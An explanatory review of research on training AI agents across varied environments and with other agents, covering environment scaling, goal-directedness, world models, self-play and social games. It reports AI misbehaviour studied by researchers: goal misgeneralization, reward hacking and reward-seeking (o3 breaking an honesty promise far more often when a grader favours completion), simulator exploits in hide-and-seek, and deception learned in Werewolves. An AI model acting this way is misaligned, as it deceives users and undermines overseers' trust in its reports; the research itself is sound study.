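Most AI agents now use a language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text before it practices tasks. *RLVE* (2025), by Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues, tested whether training in more environments improves such models. Its 400 environments are programs that generate puzzles, check the answers and make the puzzles harder as the model improves. Models trained in more environments did better on reasoning problems outside their training.

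Training on all 400 environments raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) by 3.37 percentage points on six reasoning tests. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing power. This comparison changed the kind of problem as well as the number of environments, so the experiments that varied only the number are better evidence about variety. The puzzles also require only an answer, while an agent has to act, see what happens and adjust.

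In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used tasks closer to this. They trained language models on ten kinds of information-gathering game, including twenty questions, Battleship and Minesweeper. In some experiments they left one kind of game out of training and then tested the model on it. Practice at the other games could improve its play at the omitted one. However, the text the model had learned from earlier probably described all of these games, so the omitted game was not entirely new to it.

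Researchers can also generate environments automatically. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 artificial environments that imitate everyday services, each with a database and an average of 35 tools. Agents trained only in these environments did well on three separate tests of tool use. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), an agent that plays video games, can practice in three-dimensional worlds that the model Genie 3 generates from a text description or an image. It attempts tasks, another model scores its attempts, and later versions of the agent learn from the scored attempts.

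The number of training environments may matter less than what they require of agents. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained language-model agents in different environments and tested them in unfamiliar ones. Agents did better when their training had given them more information to sort through and required more planning. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than training on household tasks did, even though household tasks seem more like laboratory work. Adding irrelevant details to the training environments also helped.

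This result fits the distinction between complexity and unpredictability, since Sokoban requires planning but is predictable. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues more broadly that richer and larger-scale experience improves both what a system learns and how it generalizes. It adds that the best way to solve many tasks at once may be quite different from the best way to solve each separately.

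### Ability and goal-directedness

An agent that succeeds more often after training may have become more able, or it may be making better use of abilities it already had. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, separate these possibilities by describing agency as a profile of seven capacities that can each be more or less developed, including goal-directedness, planning and learning. Tomasello, by contrast, uses "goal-directed" for the agents at his first stage.

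*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2025) measured how fully language models use their abilities toward a given goal. The tasks used simulated blocks and required the models to gather information, reason and carry out a plan. The researchers tested each part of a task separately and used the results to estimate how well a model could do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. They then compared this estimate with the model's actual performance.

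Suppose random choices score 20 points on a task. Model A's results on parts of the task suggest it could score 80, but it scores 50. Its goal-directedness is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.5. Model B could score only 50 and gets 47, so its goal-directedness is (47 − 20)/(50 − 20), or 0.9. Model A scores higher, but Model B makes much better use of its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues found that most models were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging it to try harder helped only moderately. Newer models may well do better. The studies of environment scaling mainly report success rates, which could rise because of either ability or goal-directedness. They are therefore stronger evidence that varied training makes agents more capable than that it makes them more agentic.

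Training can also produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies. Placing the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels made the agent more likely to go for it.

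In this case, variety affected which goal the agent learned. When the coin never moved during training, "run right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so nothing favored the intended goal. Brown and Young (2026) studied such effects more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They aimed to predict an agent's goals, including unintended ones, from its training history.

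### The model inside a general agent

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can reach many different goals must have learned a model of its environment. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can use them to reconstruct that model.

Suppose each of a robot's attempts to open a stiff door has a 70 percent chance of success. The robot must choose between two goals for its next ten attempts: open the door at most k times, or open it more than k times. Its first move must show which goal it chose. If k is 6, a good agent picks "more than 6", which has a 65 percent chance of success. If k is 7, it picks "at most 7", which has a 62 percent chance. We can infer from this switch that the door opens about 70 percent of the time, even if the robot never reports a probability.

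The theorem applies this method to every action in every state. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. The agent must also be good at a wide range of goals with up to n steps. Its chance of reaching each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, an observer can estimate it with an error of at most

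√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, P is 0.7, so if δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps and about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. So an agent that can reach longer goals must contain a more accurate model, though an agent that only pursues goals one step away doesn't have to contain a model.

The theorem shows that a general agent's choices contain information about the rules of its environment. It does not show how the agent uses that information, or that the agent must simulate its actions the way Tomasello's intentional agents do. An enormous table that listed the best action for every goal in every state would meet the theorem's conditions. An observer could work out the rules of the environment from the table, but an agent following it would only look up each action.

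The theorem also doesn't require the environment to be unpredictable. The door may open or stick by chance, but the probabilities never change. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt is closer to Potts's argument about changing habitats. It shows that an agent that can adapt well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Both theorems are about what successful agents have in common, so they can't show that varied training will produce one.

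### Varied training and reward-seeking

Training may favor a general strategy that its designers do not want. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader usually scores a language model's work, and the model may learn to aim for a high score for its own sake. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A simulated boat that circles forever to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A coding model that decides not to cheat on a test because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

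*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, an agent can improve at each environment separately or improve at reasoning about reward, which may help in all of them.

Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among its environments. A habit that works in only one environment takes 500 attempts there to learn, while a strategy that works everywhere takes 5,000 attempts, which can come from any environment. With 5 environments, the model has 2,000 attempts at each, and it learns the habit for every environment well before it learns the general strategy. With 100 environments, it has only 100 attempts at each, which is too few to learn any of the habits, but it has twice the practice it needs to learn the general strategy.

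The same reasoning applies to animals that face more situations than they can inherit responses to. But the general strategy that wins need not be reward-seeking. As one reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic is also useful in many environments. The result also assumes that reasoning about reward gives the agent an advantage on average, and that it carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills. The same reader thought the model should include the disadvantages of each strategy.

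Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general mathematical framework for describing which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it in different models and training setups, and argue that measuring these pressures offers a way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

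*Physics of RL* predicts that more diverse training favors reward-seeking. Testing this requires measuring reward-seeking, which is difficult because a model that pursues its grader's approval usually behaves like one that pursues the task itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change their beliefs. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other reverses these preferences. The more the copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is.

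Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards completion | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
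| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader's supposed preference affected the later version far more. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, where the documents described trivial preferences, such as for one kind of quotation mark. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, neither a grader, the later versions changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the models had simply become more responsive to the documents.

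The o3 results concern the amount of training, so they don't test the prediction about variety. They also may not apply to all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, any of which might explain the different results.

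If the prediction is right, adding environments will not remove reward-seeking the way moving the coin removed the habit of running right. Moving the coin worked because the right-hand end of the level no longer reliably indicated reward. But every training environment has a grader whose judgment, by definition, always matches the reward, so greater variety weakens every cue except this one. Højmark and colleagues note that a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgment may do as well as one with the intended goal, in which case training cannot distinguish them.

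Reward-seeking is not in itself a transition of the kind Tomasello describes. It clearly changes what the model aims for, but the model might weigh up actions in the same way as before. It still looks like a more general form of agency, because a reward-seeker uses its knowledge of the grader to choose actions in many different situations.

### How training differs from natural selection

Training and evolution do share some mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations, also describes changes in a language model during training. For a trait that an observer can judge from the model's response alone, the equation reduces to

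change in average trait = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is their covariance, which is positive if responses with more of the trait have become more likely. Suppose half of a model's responses flatter the user (s = 1) and half do not (s = 0). If a training step makes each flattering response 1.1 times as likely and each of the others 0.9 times as likely, the covariance is 0.05, and the share of flattering responses rises from 50 to 55 percent.

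A trait can spread because it tends to accompany high rewards, even if nobody rewarded it directly. Soubki and colleagues showed this with a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed nearly every wrong hint in a later test.

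The hint is a cue, like the scent in the larva's pond. A guess among four possible answers is right 25 percent of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by following a hint that is right half the time. Once the hints are always wrong, following them becomes harmful. The experiment varied little besides the cue's reliability, and making the cue more reliable made the model depend on it more, much as the mathematical models predict.

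The shared equation holds for any process that makes some members of a population more common and others less common, so it doesn't mean that training is a form of natural selection. In Soubki and colleagues' version, the members are pairs of prompts and responses, which don't have offspring. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026), they are computations inside a single model, which don't have offspring either but gain or lose influence over what the model does.

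Most training uses gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection in a model's network so that well-rewarded responses become more likely. The model's responses all depend on the same connections, so rewarding one also changes the probability of others that the model has never tried. By contrast, a squirrel that finds a good way to hide nuts does not directly change how other squirrels behave. Evolution also relies on random mutations, most of which are useless or harmful, while gradient descent adjusts each connection in a direction that should raise the reward. Each process may therefore find forms of control that the other would miss.

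Designers also choose the reward, so a trained agent has to succeed only at what they measure. This makes training more like selective breeding than like the experiments in which fruit flies evolved better learning. Designers usually fix the size of the network in advance too, so the agent does not have to find extra food for a larger brain or delay reproducing while it learns. In the mathematical models, whether flexibility is worth having often depends on these demands. An environment that favors planning in a trained agent might therefore not favor it in an animal.

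For language models, the largest difference is that they learn from human writing before they practice anything. Training can make a response more common only if the model already produces it at least occasionally. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a trait that appears in no response can't spread, however strongly it correlates with reward. The research group Geodesic also uses simplified models to show how a model's existing habits affect what it learns during reinforcement learning. It describes how "the rich get richer": frequent habits get more chances to earn rewards, so training strengthens them further.

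Language models learn from text in which people describe planning, doubting their own judgments and making promises. A model that compares several options before acting may have learned to do so from that text, and varied training may only have made it do so more often. POET's walkers and the Adaptive Agent were not trained on such text, so they are better evidence of what an environment can produce by itself.

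## Training AI agents among other agents

Training an agent alongside other learners also gives it new problems, because each learner changes the problem for the rest as it improves. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

They illustrate the idea with a one-player game on a 19-by-19 board, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

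Humphrey's ratchet, in which animals have to become cleverer because their rivals do, is also an autocurriculum. But the challenges in an autocurriculum don't always get harder. If one player of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the first switches to scissors, and the second switches to rock. Agents that forget what they learned earlier can repeat this cycle forever. To prevent this, designers often train an agent against many of its older versions as well as its latest one.

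These experiments seem relevant to Tomasello's idea that other individuals are the main source of uncertainty, because a learning opponent is hard to predict from its past behavior. But an agent that plays against itself also always has an opponent of about its own strength, so it may learn well because the difficulty is right rather than because the opponent is unpredictable.

### Hide-and-seek

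*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes the best-known autocurriculum, in which simulated agents learn to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

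A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders score 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite score. Neither team scores for touching a box or a ramp.

| Games played | Team that adapted | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
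| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps far away before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Riding a box works only because a quirk in the simulator lets an agent push itself along while off the ground, and the box it is holding moves with it. The agents also exploited other flaws, including inaccuracies in the simulated physics. An arms race can therefore produce skills that would be useless outside the environment where agents learned them.

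The autocurriculum depended heavily on varied physical surroundings as well as on rivals. With random walls, all six strategies appeared even when one hider faced one seeker and the number and shape of the boxes never changed. Without walls, teams of one to three agents developed only four strategies, and one-on-one games produced only two. Training also depended on help that no animal gets, from a second network that had information about the whole arena and estimated how well each agent was likely to do. When that network received only what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computing power never got past using ramps.

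### Whether the skills carried over

Baker and colleagues then trained the agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world. The researchers compared these agents with some that started from scratch and others first trained by curiosity, meaning they were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the curious agents and the agents that started from scratch on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an order they had to discover, and moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping count of boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. They also learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, although hiders build shelters in almost every game.

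Agents from the first stage of training, before any had used a tool, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Agents were best at counting hidden boxes in the first stage and then got worse. But they became steadily better at returning to their starting point, doing 20 percent better in the last stage than in the first. Hide-and-seek may therefore have improved their memory, which is part of executive control, without giving them building skills they could use outside the game.

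### Language models that play against themselves

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. One model played both sides of each game, and one side's gain was the other's loss.

The training improved the models' performance on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning, none of which involved games. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. When Liu and colleagues instead trained it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, its score rose to only 39.7 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that some habits of reasoning carried over from the games. In poker, for example, the model learned to work out what would happen if it folded and what would happen if it called, and it used the same case-by-case approach in mathematics.

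Self-play on poker alone raised the average to 43.4 percent, so the other two games added little. A model already trained extensively in reasoning improved by just 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have mostly brought out abilities the smaller model already had from its training on text.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model against opponents that did not learn. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a Google model, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. The random opponent was the hardest to predict, but the model could learn nothing useful from it. This is good evidence that unpredictable opponents are not enough to improve a model's reasoning.

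In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) help separate the effect of a learning opponent from the effect of games in general. They used a language model to write new two-player games, for a total of 29 families of games. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5 percent. Self-play then added 2.4 points. Training it to imitate the larger model on non-game reasoning problems instead gave an average of 60.8 percent, nearly as high as imitating its play.

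In this experiment, most of the improvement came from imitating a better reasoner, though the model may have had less room to improve by the time self-play began. Games may improve reasoning even without a second player, since *GlyphBench* (2026) cites a study in which training on visual arcade games improved a model's reasoning about images and text.

### Learning opponents and fixed opponents

Researchers can isolate the effect of other learners by training the same model on the same game separately against opponents that learn and opponents that don't. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3-4B. The table gives the model's normalized scores after training on tic-tac-toe. Hanabi is a cooperative card game.

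| Game | Trained against itself | Trained against a fixed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, moving first | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| Connect Four, moving first | 30.7 | 20.4 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

Training on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert produced a model that was better at tic-tac-toe, and at poker when moving second, but worse at most other games. A model trained on poker against a fixed expert scored zero on every other game.

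Variety among opponents may have a similar effect. In *MAGE* (2026), a model trained against several kinds of tic-tac-toe opponent adapted to a stronger opponent faster than a model trained against a single opponent. By contrast, *GIFT* (2026) found that the choice of opponent mainly affected how well the model played the game it had trained on and made relatively little difference to its results on general tests.

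He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, got the opposite result from Yuan and colleagues, using games closer to the social life that Tomasello has in mind. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves who know each other hide among four villagers. The players talk, then vote on whom to execute, and the villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves.

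He and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning players. They then trained it on three games in three different ways, rewarding it mainly for winning. They tested it on three new games against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model.

| Further training | Wins in trained games | Wins in new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 40% |
| One player, with fixed teammates and opponents | 81% | 54% |
| A whole team, with fixed opponents | 80% | 47% |
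| Both teams (self-play) | 69% | 43% |

The self-play figures come from early in training, because training later collapsed and the model began writing until it reached the length limit. The advantage of training a single player is less certain than the table suggests. When He and colleagues repeated that training, wins in new games had fallen to 38 percent by the same point, and ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 46 percent.

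A fixed opponent can therefore be enough for large gains, at least in the games a model trains on. It may have worked better here than in Yuan and colleagues' experiment because players' roles and conversations change from game to game, so a single memorized strategy is less useful. Because the model had someone to play against in all these comparisons, they show the effect of opponents that learn but not the effect of having other players at all.

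### Coordination, deception and restraint

He and colleagues found that players on the villagers' side became better at identifying hidden opponents and coordinating their votes, and that these skills carried over fairly well to new games. Across all six games, the side's win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not an opponent in training, rose from 41 to 57 percent.

Deception carried over much less to another opponent. When the model played the hidden side, its win rate against the training opponent rose from 52 to 74 percent, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 37.5 percent. It had apparently learned what fooled one opponent. It also told fewer outright lies and more often accused players it knew to be innocent, which others could not easily disprove.

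The model also settled into narrow conventions. At one point, about half of its speeches nearly copied an earlier speech. With further training, its win rate rose from 81 to 86 percent in the games it trained on but fell from 54 to 45 percent in new games. In one new game, Resistance, spies are supposed to sabotage missions. As a spy, the model went from sabotaging 98 percent of the missions it could to 60 percent, and its wins fell from 52 out of 60 to 27.

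Another game tests something like inhibition. In Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word, and those who know it have to give clues without revealing it. Imitating winning players made the model much less likely to say the word. Further training on wins and losses partly reversed this, raising the rate at which the model gave the word as a clue from 5 to 20 percent. Competition had improved coordination but not this form of restraint, which is evidence against a general gain in executive control.

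*Stratagem* (2026) suggests why training on wins can produce such narrow skills. A win rewards whatever led to it, so a rule that works only in poker, such as "King beats Queen", gets as much credit as a general method like calculating the average payoff of each choice. *Stratagem* gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning could be useful elsewhere, and reports better results in mathematics.

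These results also don't show that self-play created a new level of control. The language models may have learned from text to compare options, and the hide-and-seek agents' behavior doesn't show whether they imagined moving a ramp before they moved it.

### Competition and cooperation as sources of challenges

Competition creates new challenges because each side has to respond to the other's solutions. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation can also produce an autocurriculum, though this seems less likely because two partners have no reason to change a convention that works. Their reason is that solving one conflict within a group tends to create another.

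Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage, which costs each herder 2. The owner gains 8, but the group as a whole loses 10. A fine of 9 would make the extra cow unprofitable, but suppose enforcing it costs 3. A herder who enforces it alone pays 3 to avoid losing 2, so everyone would rather leave it to someone else. The group now needs a second rule about who enforces the first, and that rule also needs enforcing.

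The new challenges in this example still come from conflicting interests, but the conflicts are now within the group. This matters for Tomasello's account of humans, in which shared conventions make people more predictable. If everyone wanted the same thing, a good convention could end the sequence of challenges. Leibo and colleagues think humans kept building on earlier innovations because of their unusually long cultural memory, while other animals' arms races may often go in circles. On that view, the challenges posed by others are not enough to explain what is distinctive about humans.

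Yuan and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of training. They put their models into two systems in which several copies of a model answer questions together, through debate in one and collaboration in the other.

| Trained on | Score in debate | Score in collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| No games | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Poker | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Hanabi | 73.7 | 81.5 |
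| All three | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models learn competitive skills from competitive games and cooperative skills from cooperative ones. The debate scores fit this, but poker, a competitive game, helped collaboration as much as Hanabi did, and the differences are small. The clearest result is that the model trained on all three games did best in both systems, which could be due to the variety of games as much as the mix of competition and cooperation.

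### Environments based on Tomasello's ideas

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), in *The SocialAI School*, built simulated worlds based on the work of Tomasello and the psychologist Jerome Bruner. An agent has to reach an apple in a small room, usually with help from a scripted partner. The partner might point to the box that contains the apple.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning followed their partner's pointing 95 percent of the time when the objects were ones they had trained on. When the partner pointed to one of two doors instead, they succeeded 45 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They had practiced both opening a door and following a point, but they could not combine the two.

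Another test copied an experiment in which children, but not apes, learned their partner's role in a joint task by playing their own. One agent learned to push a marble onward after a partner had passed it over, while a control agent learned to push the same marble with no partner. The agent trained with a partner was then slightly slower than the control to learn the partner's role, perhaps because it had learned to wait. After training on six other joint tasks, it learned the role about as fast as the control. The test found no benefit from social experience, and it isolates that factor better than most of the experiments with language models because the control differed mainly in having no partner.

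Kovač and colleagues found that agents could learn a longer social routine, such as making eye contact and asking for help, if they also practiced easier versions. They tested GPT-4 in a text version where the partner named the color of the right box. It succeeded 75 percent of the time after seeing examples with boxes, but only 55 percent when the examples used other objects. The test used a 2023 model and 20 short trials, so it is weak evidence about current models.

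Later work has moved from simulated rooms to conversation. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) draws on Vygotsky and uses conversations designed as lessons to train language models to learn better from feedback. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) takes up Tomasello's claim that people are motivated to share goals and attention for the sake of sharing, not just for an outside reward.

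None of this tests whether uncertainty about a partner leads to joint goals. The partners in the SocialAI School follow fixed scripts, so an agent has no need to make agreements with them or enforce those agreements. A better test would pair two learning agents, make one agent's choices harder to predict without changing the task, and check whether the agents begin to make commitments and correct each other when one breaks them.
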